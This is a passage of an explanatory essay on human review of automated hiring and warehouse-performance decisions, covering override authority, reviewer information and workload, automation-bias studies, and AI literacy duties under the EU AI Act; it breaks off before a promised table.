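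The authority to override a decision is easiest to defend when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks. A supervisor who knows that a warehouse picker's scanner was broken should be able to cancel the resulting warning at once, because her reason is specific and someone else can verify it. Her case for an override is weaker if the data are correct and she simply thinks the score is too harsh, because she may be wrong more often than the software.

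An employer could therefore let reviewers correct factual errors immediately but ask for a second opinion when they disagree only with the software's assessment. This would probably prevent some harmful overrides, but it would also make biased software harder to correct when reviewers can't explain why they disagree with it. Danish recruiters at Jobindex, for example, reduced the gender skew in their AI's list, probably without knowing it was there, so they could not have given a factual reason for doing so. An employer that adopts this rule has to check the tool's overall results for bias, since reviewers will no longer be correcting it by accident.

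## The information and time a reviewer needs

A reviewer can give a factual reason for an override only if she has the facts and enough time to read them. The scores of the applicant with the bad microphone and the picker with the broken scanner don't look odd. The software calculated both correctly from bad data, so the reviewer has to look beyond the scores to find the fault.

### What the reviewer should see

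The table lists six kinds of information that could give a reviewer good reason to disagree with the software. The examples are invented.

| Information | Error it could expose for the rejected applicant | Error it could expose for the worker flagged for low output |
|---|---|---|
| The underlying file | The recording doesn't match the transcript | The scanner log has gaps in the middle of his shifts |
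| Facts the software lacked | She told the recruiter that her microphone was failing | His supervisor knows that the scanner was broken |
| The factors behind the score | She lost most points for short answers, which don't matter in this job | The target ignores the weight of the goods he handles |
| The error rate for similar cases | The tool is usually wrong about people with poor audio | Most earlier flags for this scanner model were equipment faults |
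| Group-level results | The tool rejects people with foreign accents more often than equally qualified native speakers | Night-shift workers get most of the flags because their targets are too high |
| Later outcomes of past decisions | People hired despite similar scores did well | Workers' output recovered once they had new scanners |

A reviewer can usually decide a single case with the file and the missing facts. A list of the factors behind a score is less reliable, because it can repeat the error. If the automated screen lists "unclear answers" as the reason for a low score, a reviewer who reads only the garbled transcript will probably agree.

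Error rates help a reviewer only if they describe cases like the one under review. Suppose a tool correctly assesses 95% of applicants with good audio and 45% of those with poor audio. If one applicant in ten has poor audio, the tool is right 90% of the time overall, and a reviewer who knows only that figure will trust the tool far too much when an applicant has poor audio.

Some reviewers aren't told how often a system's labels prove correct. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, software that officials in Catalonia use to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials disagree with it only 3.2% of the time. The system doesn't show them that about 18% of the prisoners it classes as high risk go on to reoffend. The label may still pick out people with above-average risk, but an official who takes "high risk" to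 mean "will probably reoffend" is usually wrong.

The overseer is mainly responsible for collecting group-level results, since a single file reveals little about bias, but she should tell reviewers what she finds. A recruiter who knows that the tool marks down people with accents has a reason to listen to the interview recording.

An employer cannot see how the applicants it rejected would have done in the job. It can partly make up for this by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants whom the tool rejected, without telling the interviewers which ones they are.

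### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes how a computer fault at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, showed what people can do with good information. Call workers at the hotline decide whether to investigate reports of abuse or neglect. From August 2016, a tool gave most reports a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for the risk of a child's removal from home reached 18, the tool marked the report for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close it.

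The fault fed wrong inputs into some scores, often zeros in place of real records. Most of the resulting errors were small. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones the workers had seen.

Workers investigated 66% of all reports the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it marked by mistake. They did better when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers' visits supported these choices. More than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low later received services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

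The results are encouraging, but workers still investigated most of the reports that the tool had flagged by mistake. A "mistake" here means a score that differed from the one the tool should have produced, and even the right score might have been a poor guide to the child's safety. Nobody visited the families whose reports the workers closed.

The workers reached different conclusions because they had other evidence, though they probably didn't notice the fault itself. They had the information from the call, which the tool did not use, and could open the county's records, which still held the correct family history. They also had time to read those records and experience of making the decision without a score. They could depart from the score freely in ordinary cases, and with a supervisor's agreement in mandatory ones.

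De-Arteaga and colleagues identified these conditions partly by talking to county staff, but they could not test each one separately because they were analysing past decisions. They also wonder whether people hired after the tool arrived would do as well, having never worked without it. An employer could guard against this by having new recruiters judge some files without a score.

For a personnel officer reviewing the picker's case, the equivalent of the phone call is a conversation with him.

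### Explanations that persuade

An employer might hope that explaining each score would save reviewers from reading the file. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested explanations with 240 people who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Participants saw a car's photographs, specifications and asking price, and an AI's verdict on whether the price was reasonable. The verdict was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants also saw two more AI verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the specifications, some also saw written explanations, and some saw both.

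The researchers measured appropriate reliance, which means following correct advice and overriding wrong advice. The table compares people who saw only the overall verdict with people who saw everything.

| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Appropriate reliance (all right decisions) | 61.8% | 66.9% |

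Appropriate reliance rose because people followed the AI more often, and the AI was usually right. People got no better at telling right advice from wrong. They seem to have caught fewer of its errors, though that result is less certain because the AI was wrong about only a quarter of the cars. Even with all the extra information, they did worse than the AI would have done alone.

If people kept following and overriding the tool at the rates in the table, the fuller display would improve decisions only while the tool was right more than about 47% of the time. In the earlier example, the tool is right 45% of the time for applicants with poor audio. For them, the fuller display would make decisions slightly worse, even though they are the applicants who most need a reviewer to disagree with the tool.

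Much of the effect came from cases where the two extra verdicts agreed. In those cases, showing the verdicts raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, and lowered the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, showing them made almost no difference. Yet agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right. The same model had produced both verdicts, and Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether the verdicts agreed or not. A hiring tool that shows separate scores for a CV and an interview could mislead recruiters in the same way if both scores come from one model, because they are not independent opinions.

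Explanations can also draw people away from the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. The documents behind each verdict were one click away on the same screen. Explanations made no detectable difference to how often people used the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. But people without explanations were more likely to open all the documents (83%) than people with explanations (55% to 57%).

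Participants cited the documents more often than anything else as a basis for their decisions. Warren and colleagues note that in earlier studies, which provided links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people followed the links. A recruiter is therefore more likely to check a recording if it appears beside the score than if she has to log in to another system to find it.

### Accuracy figures and warning lights

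Instead of explaining its advice, a system can indicate how far to trust it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, which they have published as a preprint. They gave 72 physicians with training in AI six written cases and recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. (An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, had found that wrong recommendations made such physicians' diagnoses less accurate.)

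The trial's design combines a general figure, ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, with a rating and a coloured light for each case. The rating and light are based on three language models' average confidence in the recommendation. According to the trial's registration record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the light was to be red if that average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if all three models were fully confident, and orange otherwise.

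Physicians who saw both signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The score covered the diagnoses they considered, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. Since half of the recommendations contained errors, a general rise or fall in trust would have helped in some cases and hurt in others. The signals therefore probably helped physicians decide which recommendations to doubt. The trial can't show whether the general figure or the coloured light had the larger effect, because the same physicians received both.

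A general warning that an AI can err may do less than a signal about a particular case. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, people classified patterns of dark and light cells with help from an AI that gave wrong advice on one type of pattern. They misclassified 35% of those patterns without a warning and 32% with one, while people who had no AI misclassified 4%. The warning seemed to help more once people worked without the AI, when the error rates were 24% without the warning and 15% with it.

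Warning lights will be less reliable in hiring if errors are rarer there than in the trial. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of the recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, 89% of red lights mark real errors. If 5% are wrong, only about 30% do, and a recruiter who keeps getting false alarms may stop checking them.

The trial's method for setting the light also transfers badly, because three language models that all read the same garbled transcript could be fully confident in the same bad score. An employer also seldom knows a hiring tool's overall accuracy, but it can measure transcript accuracy by having people check a sample against the recordings. It could then run a second transcription program on every interview and show a red light when the two transcripts differ a lot. In the warehouse, the light could turn red when a scanner's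 log has unexplained gaps.

### Judging the file before seeing the score

An employer can also hide the score until the reviewer has recorded her own decision. This protects her first judgement from the score's influence, but protects her final decision much less.

Agudo and colleagues had 150 people in Spain judge three defendants from witness statements, with advice from a fictitious AI. In the last case, the AI's assessment contradicted the statements. Of the people who judged that case before seeing the assessment, 66.2% were right, compared with 36.8% of those who saw it first. But after the first group saw the wrong assessment and could confirm or change their verdicts, only 43.2% were right. At that step, 34.2% of the second group were right, a difference that chance could explain.

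Only 25 of the 150 people fully accepted the wrong assessment, so many of the others must have moved to the middle option, a "medium" probability of guilt. An employer should therefore store each reviewer's initial judgement as well as the final decision, because some reviewers judged better at the start.

Seeing the AI's assessment first can also help. In the two cases where the assessment was right, 63.2% of people who had seen it judged both correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who had not.

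Professionals may hold on to their first judgement more firmly. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their findings before seeing the AI's changed only 5% of the findings the AI disagreed with. The table shows how often the radiologists were right about the findings that experts are most likely to agree on.

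| | Saw the AI from the start | Judged first |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

On these figures, judging before seeing the AI's answer improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than about two thirds of the time. With 19 people, the study is too small to establish that threshold, but it shows the trade-off. The AI was right on about 94% of all findings, and radiologists who judged first were about as accurate overall (90%) as those who saw its answers from the start (91%).

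Judging first took no longer on average (about 190 seconds per X-ray either way), but the times varied so much that the study could have missed a difference. Judging first might add more time in hiring, because a recruiter who would otherwise glance at the score has to read the file.

In newer studies, people's reliance on AI also depended on when they saw its output. Physicians deferred more to AI advice when they saw it first, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. In *First Impressions* (2026), shoppers who had already read other customers' reviews often didn't change their opinion after reading an AI summary. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an exploratory analysis of 27 people whose first answers differed from an AI's, in which each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale lowered the odds of adopting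 the AI's answer by about 42%, after allowing for whether either answer was right. Confident reviewers may therefore keep their first answer even when it is wrong.

Judging first makes a reviewer more independent, but not necessarily more accurate. Getting a second opinion on every disagreement with the tool would also take a lot of time. In the earlier example, where the reviewer is right 72% of the time and the tool 85%, they would disagree on about 35% of files. For every 48 files the reviewer reads, a second person would have to read about 17, which would take nearly three hours at ten minutes each.

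### What fits into a working day

A reviewer who has to get through 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. In that time she can read 300 words, at 250 words a minute, but she can't watch a ten-minute interview or call a supervisor about a scanner. If she spends ten minutes on each file, she can review 48 a day, or 12% of the total.

The table compares these two workloads with the time people had, or took, in the studies described above.

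| Time per file | Files one reviewer can read in eight hours | Reviewers needed for 400 files a day |
|---|---|---|
| 72 seconds | 400 | 1 |
| 190 seconds (veterinary radiologists' average) | 151 | 3 |
| 5 minutes (limit for each claim in the fact-checking study) | 96 | 5 |
| 10 minutes | 48 | 9 |
| 12.5 minutes (planned average for the physicians) | 38 | 11 |

The evidence for warning lights and for keeping documents on the same screen comes from people who had at least four times as long as this reviewer. It doesn't show that either would work as well in 72 seconds, when she may have no time to act on a red light.

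An employer with one reviewer and 400 files must have the reviewer either glance at every file or read a few properly. Reading 48 properly is usually more useful, provided the employer admits that the software alone decided the other 352. If the employer describes all 400 as "reviewed by a person", it misleads the applicants and probably its own managers.

### Choosing which files to read

The employer then has to decide which 48 files the reviewer will read. Suppose the tool rejects 400 applicants in a day, 40 of them wrongly. It marks 100 of the rejections as uncertain, and 20 of those are wrong. The other 20 errors are among the 300 rejections not marked uncertain. If the reviewer catches every error in the files she reads, she will find the following number of errors on average.

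| Which 48 files she reads | Errors found per day | Confident rejections read |
|---|---|---|
| A random sample of all 400 | 4.8 | 36 |
| Only uncertain rejections | 9.6 | 0 |
| 38 uncertain rejections and 10 random confident ones | 8.3 | 10 |

An overseer who reads only uncertain rejections finds the most errors, but misses the 20 among the confident ones. With the mixed sample, she finds about one fewer error per day, but after 20 working days she will have read 200 confident rejections and found about 13 errors in them. She can then estimate that the error rate among confident rejections is between about 4% and 11%, which gives her a baseline for noticing a new fault.

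An employer shouldn't rely only on the tool's own measure of uncertainty to decide which files to send to the reviewer. The employer can also send a file when the audio is poor, a document is missing or the applicant has reported a technical problem. It could do the same for people with unusual careers, since the tool may have learned from few applicants like them.

She won't catch every error. Participants in the used-car experiment who saw only the overall verdict overrode 43.8% of the wrong verdicts. At that rate, she would correct fewer than four of the day's 40 errors by reviewing the mixed sample. The employer could plant test cases to find out her actual rate and whether hiring another reviewer or fixing the transcripts would help more.

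Sampling is a poor fit for dismissals. The harm to each person is greater, and a picker facing dismissal gains nothing if the reviewer reads somebody else's file. There are usually far fewer cases, too. Ten proposed dismissals at 45 minutes each take seven and a half hours, so one reviewer could read every file in a day and still have time to phone each worker's supervisor.

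## What general AI literacy training changes

AI literacy training can be given to the whole workforce, while only the few people who review decisions get the authority, the files and the time to read them. Researchers have tested fairly often whether such courses improve knowledge. They know much less about whether people who take a course then catch more of the AI's wrong recommendations, which is what matters to a rejected applicant.

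### What the courses teach

*AI literacy*, guidance from the German federal regulator Bundesnetzagentur, suggests building a programme in three stages. The first covers basic terms, the main types of AI and their general risks. The second covers the AI the organisation uses, and the third covers particular roles. Someone who has finished only the first stage may know that transcription software makes mistakes, but not that her employer's tool makes more of them when the microphone is poor.

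*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Interface, sorts people into levels by what they do with AI. Each level builds on the one before.

| Who | What they learn | What the employer records |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant staff and contractors | What AI is, which systems the firm uses, common risks and where to report problems | That the training took place |
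| People whose jobs require an AI system | How that system fails, how to check its output and when to call someone | Training on that system, and why it suits the role |
| People who operate or oversee high-risk systems | How to spot malfunctions and bias, and when and how to override | An assessment of each person's competence, repeated at least once a year |

General AI literacy training corresponds to the first row. Interface puts recruitment screening tools in the last row, so under its scheme a recruiter who uses one needs much more than an awareness course. Interface also notes that corporate training often concentrates on productivity and tool use. A firm that buys an "AI literacy" course may therefore get a short session on writing better prompts.

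### What Article 4 requires

Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. It covers companies that provide or use AI systems, and it applies to office chatbots as well as high-risk hiring tools. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows how the wording changed on 27 July 2026.

| | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| What the employer must do | Take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" | "Take measures to support the development of AI literacy" |
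| Results for individuals | No separate sentence | No duty to "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual" |

A November 2025 proposal would have replaced the duty with encouragement, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*. Legislators kept the duty but weakened it.

The amendment weakens the duty less than it may appear to, because the original wording, "to their best extent", was never a guarantee. If 200 employees took a course and 60 failed the final test, a regulator applying the original text could have asked why the employer didn't offer those 60 another session. The employer can reply under the amended text that it supported their learning and did not have to produce a result.

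An employer must still take into account what its staff already know, how they will use the system and whom it will affect. Showing the same chatbot video to payroll clerks and recruiters who reject applicants might not be enough. The Bundesnetzagentur advises employers to keep records of their training, because a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. But it says that Article 4 doesn't require a standard course, a certificate or an AI officer. A firm could comply with Article 4 without giving anyone the power to override a decision.

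The act's definition of AI literacy mentions "affected persons", which would include applicants and workers whom software scores, but the duty itself is narrower. The Bundesnetzagentur reads it as covering people who operate or use AI on the organisation's behalf. On that reading, an employer need not train a picker who is subject to the AI but doesn't use it. The act also defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce its output. A leaderboard that only adds up completed tasks probably falls outside that definition, even if a picker can lose his job because of it.

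### What a quiz can and can't show

Attendance is the easiest thing for an employer to count, but it shows only that people were there. Quizzes are better, though people can learn the material in a unit without gaining much general understanding. For example, *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited*, a 2025 paper, followed trainees through a course for AI users that was part of a robotics competition. Their scores on the end-of-unit quizzes rose, but their scores on two general tests of AI literacy did not improve significantly. The first group had only 13 trainees, so the tests could easily have missed a modest gain.

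When scores rise after a course, part of the gain may have other causes. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations about AI with static materials and a basic control condition. On one topic, the simulation group improved from 0.69 to 0.81 and the basic control group from 0.63 to 0.71. Only the simulation group's gain was statistically significant, but the control group's was two thirds as large. An employer that tested only its trainees would have credited the simulations with the whole improvement. On another topic, people who used the static materials improved more than those who used the simulations, so an expensive interactive course isn't necessarily better than a plain one.

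*Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested a role-playing exercise on 274 adults in the United States. Those who did the exercise rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 in the control group. The higher ratings could reflect either knowledge or overconfidence. Trust in AI fell by similar amounts in both groups, perhaps because both had learned about AI's limitations.

Lower trust in a tool helps only if people become more doubtful of its wrong recommendations than of its right ones. The table compares two hypothetical training courses, assuming the tool is right in 85 of 100 yes-or-no decisions.

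| | Right recommendations followed | Wrong recommendations overridden | Right decisions per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any course | 90% | 40% | 82.5 |
| After a course that makes reviewers doubt everything more | 80% | 50% | 75.5 |
| After a course that helps them recognise the tool's errors | 90% | 60% | 85.5 |

After the first course, reviewers catch more of the tool's errors and would probably call themselves more careful. But they make seven more wrong decisions in every 100, because they reject more of its good advice.

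An employer can find out which kind of course it has bought by training a randomly chosen half of its reviewers first. Before training the other half, it gives all the reviewers the same test files, some with right recommendations and some with wrong ones. This costs little more than training everyone at once and provides the untrained comparison group that most employers lack.

Standard AI literacy tests are poorly suited to the workplace. A 2024 review cited by Interface found that the validated tests were designed for students and the general public. Interface therefore recommends developing a good workplace test before introducing a certificate, which could otherwise become a formality.

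### Trained physicians who received wrong advice

The most useful evidence on how trained people handle wrong AI advice comes from medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course covering what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate answers critically. The trial's entry rules required at least ten hours of structured training with hands-on practice, according to FindATrial's *Measuring automation bias in doctors using AI for diagnosis*. These physicians therefore knew far more about AI than someone who has taken an hour-long staff course.

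They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the participants received recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
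| Cases with the right diagnosis in first place | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points. These averages understate the effect of bad advice because they include the three cases with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, physicians put the right diagnosis first in only about 62% of the cases with bad advice. The effect was probably even larger among people who read the advice, since only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

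The trial can't show whether AI literacy training works, because all the physicians in it were trained. Suppose untrained physicians would also have scored 84.9% with error-free advice. The table shows what the training's effect would have been for each of three possible scores they might have had with the flawed advice.

| Untrained physicians' score with flawed advice | What the course would have done |
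|---|---|
| 60% | Prevented about half the damage |
| 73% | Made almost no difference |
| 78% | Made physicians more vulnerable, perhaps by making them too comfortable with ChatGPT |

The trial's results are compatible with all three, but they do establish that a substantial problem remained after a substantial course. In the trial by Qazi and colleagues, confidence signals improved the scores of AI-trained physicians, which also suggests that training had left room for improvement.

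Recruiters might do worse than these physicians after the same course. The physicians had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case and could ignore ChatGPT, whereas a recruiter may have only a minute or two and a score already on her screen. But errors were more frequent in the trial than they would be with a good hiring tool, so recruiters' overall loss in accuracy could be smaller.

Earlier research also found that technical expertise didn't eliminate the problem. *Misplaced Trust* (2020) compared people with different levels of machine-learning expertise on tasks such as identifying animals. Even people who understood the technology followed wrong recommendations when the system reported very low confidence, on tasks that participants could usually do without help. The study took place online, so the researchers could not make sure that people were paying attention.

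### Knowing about AI and noticing its influence

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether trained people can tell when AI has misled them and then correct themselves. In the study, 185 medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked on a diagnostic case. They ranked the likely diagnoses, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again.

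Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the 94 students whose accuracy didn't change. They could apparently tell that the AI had changed their minds, but not whether the change was an improvement. The AI helped weaker students most. Like the physicians' trial, the study doesn't show what the teaching contributed, because all the students attended the lecture.

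For hiring, the closest evidence comes from Wilson and colleagues, who gave people biased recommendations and had them choose between equally qualified applicants. Asked how much they had heard or read about AI in hiring, just over half of the participants said they knew a little. In an exploratory analysis, participants' answers did not help predict who would resist the bias.

This is weak evidence about training, because the question measured familiarity with a subject in the news rather than the ability to check a recommendation. It had only three possible answers, and someone who had read one newspaper article might have given the same answer as someone who had taken a course.

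Participants' opinions of the AI's recommendations helped predict their choices, which Wilson and colleagues see as a reason to study literacy training further. But participants gave those opinions after choosing applicants, so some may have called the recommendations good because they had followed them. Participants with a low opinion of the recommendations were also sometimes influenced by them. Wilson and colleagues therefore want courses to teach people to judge an AI's performance while they work with it. They also recommend teaching with examples of bias that contradict common stereotypes, because people may be watching only for bias that fits them.

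*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes a survey in four European countries in which people with higher AI literacy had more trust in health information from AI. The survey can't show that literacy increased their trust, since people who already like AI may be keener to learn about it. Greater trust is also reasonable if the information is usually right. But an employer can't assume that an AI literacy course will make its staff more sceptical.

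### Practising on the system's own failures

An employer can let people work through some of AI's mistakes instead of telling them that it makes them. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared the two approaches with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which the aid raised no alarm, while the others were only warned that it might fail.

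People who had experienced the missed alarms monitored the process more carefully and made fewer omission errors. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more carefully than other participants did, and followed wrong ones just as readily. They seem to have learned only about the particular failure they had seen. With only 24 participants, though, the study could have missed a smaller effect on how people handled the diagnoses.

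A warehouse supervisor who has practised with missing alerts might learn to look for broken scanners that the software hasn't flagged, but she might still approve a mistaken proposal to dismiss someone. To prepare her for mistaken proposals, the employer would have to include them in the practice. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 medical review, similarly recommends training clinicians in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, but it doesn't test this training.

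Training can reduce some errors caused by automation bias, even if it doesn't eliminate them all. Bahner and colleagues reduced omission errors through practice, and Skitka reduced commission errors by telling students about them in advance. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", which is a fair summary if "prevented" means eliminated.

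Ordinary files make poor practice material because AI tools make too few errors on them. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study practised on only eight applications with AI. A tool that is right 85% of the time makes an average of 1.2 errors on eight random files, and a recruiter would have more than a one in four chance of finishing the practice without seeing it fail.

An employer should choose practice files with many more errors than usual, such as ten wrong recommendations out of 20. Afterwards, it should tell reviewers how often the tool is really wrong, or they may start to override half of its recommendations. The feedback also needs to explain how they could have found each error, for example by pointing out that a transcript breaks off halfway through an answer, so that a recruiter knows what to look for in the next file. If she is told only that the AI was wrong, she just becomes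 more suspicious.

Practice goes out of date when a software update from the vendor introduces new faults. General knowledge might then be more useful. A recruiter who understands that a score depends on a transcript could work out that a new transcription program needs checking, even if her practice files came from the old one. This is a plausible benefit of a general course, but Bahner and colleagues' experiment didn't test it.

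### The case for training everyone

Broad training can affect uses of AI that no overseer knows about. An overseer for the screening tool may see every score it produces without knowing that a manager has pasted three CVs into a chatbot and asked which applicant to hire. Several of the recruiters whom Surati and colleagues interviewed used general-purpose AI to write interview questions or summarise conversations. The firm can't review uses it doesn't know about, so it depends on the person using the AI to know that a summary may be wrong and that applicants' data may be confidential.

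Training can also help workers use their rights to information under California's SB 947 and Italy's new rule. A picker who doesn't realise that his warning came from a scanner log is unlikely to ask about the log. A union representative or employment adviser who understands such systems could ask on his behalf, and notice when several workers have the same problem.

The AI Act recognises this wider purpose. According to the copy of its recitals on Springlex (2024), the European Artificial Intelligence Board should help promote public understanding of AI's risks and people's rights. But since Article 4 probably doesn't oblige employers to train the picker or the applicant, others will have to provide much of this teaching. Interface mentions Elements of AI, a free Finnish course with more than two million enrolments, and a British programme that aims to train 10 million workers by 2030. The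 size of these programmes is little evidence of what people learned, but they can reach job seekers whom no employer would train.

The strongest practical argument for general AI literacy training is that it can make workers more likely to report faults. A single report can expose a fault that affects everyone, while an override corrects only one decision. Suppose the same software error makes the scanners of 50 warehouse pickers lose data. If each picker has a 1% chance of recognising and reporting the problem on a given day, and they act independently, there is about a 39% chance that somebody reports it that day. If a course raises each picker's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 92%.

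These percentages are invented, and an employer would have to measure whether its own course has any such effect. The example does show that training can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make most reviewers more accurate, because a report from one of the few people whose behaviour it changes could lead an overseer to halt the tool. Some reports will be false alarms, but testing a scanner takes only a few minutes, and an undetected fault could get people dismissed.

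Staff can report a fault only if they know where to send the report, and Interface covers this in its most basic level of training. This may be the most useful part of the course. An employer could measure its effect by comparing how many reports arrive, and how many are correct, before and after the training.

Managers need some of the same knowledge because they decide how overseers work. A personnel director who thinks a human signature guarantees a careful review may give one person 400 files a day. If she understands automation bias, she has a reason to ask how long each file takes and what the reviewer can see. She may also ask a vendor for error rates by type of applicant before buying the tool.

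General AI literacy training gives the employer more people to choose from when it appoints an overseer or a deputy. A recruiter who has taken the basic course and reported two real faults has shown some of the judgement an overseer needs. She would still need practice in recognising the errors that particular system makes, and the authority to stop the system.

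## The argument for overseers over general training, tested premise by premise

An employer with a limited budget may have to choose between giving a few people the means to oversee its software and giving everyone a course about AI. The argument for overseers goes like this:

1. A wrong decision stays wrong unless somebody can reverse it.
2. General training gives nobody the power to reverse a decision.
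3. A named person with power and information will use both well.
4. An employer should therefore spend its money on overseers rather than on general training.

None of the studies described so far compared the two safeguards directly, so the conclusion depends on how well each premise holds up.

### Reversing errors and preventing them

In a single case, someone does have to be able to reverse the error. The applicant with the bad microphone stays rejected until a person with authority over her application changes the result. An appeals panel or a court could do this as well as an overseer. But Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that a right to ask for human review puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed. Many of them don't know how to ask or can't afford to.

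An employer can also prevent errors instead of reversing them. Suppose a tool rejects 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and a better transcription program would halve the wrongful rejections. Installing it would spare 50 people without any overrides. Green argues that officials who trust an algorithm so little that they want people to override it regularly should improve it or stop using it.

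Somebody still needs the authority to choose, configure and replace the program, but that person may never read an applicant's file.

### People who already have the power

Many people who take a general course already have the authority to override the software, though the course itself doesn't give it to them. Green notes that officials in most high-stakes public settings can override it, as can many hiring managers. They may instead lack time, information or skill. A course might improve their skill, while formally appointing them as overseers might only give them a title.

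People without the authority to change a decision can also prompt someone who has it to act. A picker who recognises that a scanner fault led to his warning can report it to the overseer, who can cancel the warning.

Even so, a course leaves many causes of error in place. The physicians who followed ChatGPT's errors had completed a 20-hour course. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the act's focus on vendors doesn't adequately address how a system's design and the context of its use cause automation bias. A recruiter who has learned about automation bias but has 72 seconds for each file still works under the conditions that produce it.

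### Whether people use their power well

The premise that a named person will use power and information well has the least support. Participants in the recruiting experiments could reject the software's advice, but in one experiment they usually followed it when it was severely biased, and in another they often overruled it when it was right.

Green describes similar failures in public services, in studies from 2021 or earlier. Police officers in London trusted a facial recognition system too much, judging its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges added errors and biases of their own. They regularly departed from the advice of risk-scoring tools, but often to detain defendants whom the tools recommended for release, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

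Green concludes that the vast majority of research shows people can't reliably do what oversight rules require of them. Sterz and colleagues read the research as mixed, and cite cases where people did catch a system's mistakes. They also describe a promising method called conformal prediction, in which software proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set holds one answer, that answer is used, and if it holds several, a person chooses among them. On certain tasks, people who had to choose from the set made more accurate decisions than people who could choose freely. That supports keeping people involved but hardly supports giving them more authority, since the method works by restricting their choice. The more recent trial of warning lights for physicians also suggests that design matters.

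A good overseer may also get worse at the job. Gaube and colleagues warn that relying on AI can erode the expertise people need to oversee it, because they practise less and get less feedback. A recruiter who could spot a wrongly rejected engineer in her first year might be worse at it in her fifth if software has screened most of the applications since. To maintain her skill, her employer would have to pay for regular practice as well as for the time she spends overseeing.

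### A worked comparison

An example with invented numbers shows how good a reviewer has to be before more authority helps. A tool rejects 1,000 applicants, 900 rightly and 100 wrongly. The reviewer examines a random share *p* of the rejections. She recognises a wrong rejection with probability *d*, and mistakes a right one for a wrong one with probability *f*. Her judgement takes effect with probability *a*, which is less than 1 if, for example, her manager sometimes blocks her overrides. The net gain in right decisions is

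*p* × *a* × (100*d* − 900*f*)

Suppose the overseer examines 20% of the files, recognises 30% of the wrong rejections among them and mistakes 5% of the right ones for wrong. Her 200 files contain 20 wrong rejections, of which she finds six, and 180 right ones, of which she misjudges nine. If half of these judgements lead to overrides, she corrects three decisions and makes 4.5 correct ones wrong on average, a net loss of 1.5 correct decisions.

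The employer could train her so that she recognises 45% of wrong rejections, give her full authority, or give her full authority with more time and better information. The table shows the net gain for each choice and how it changes with *f*.

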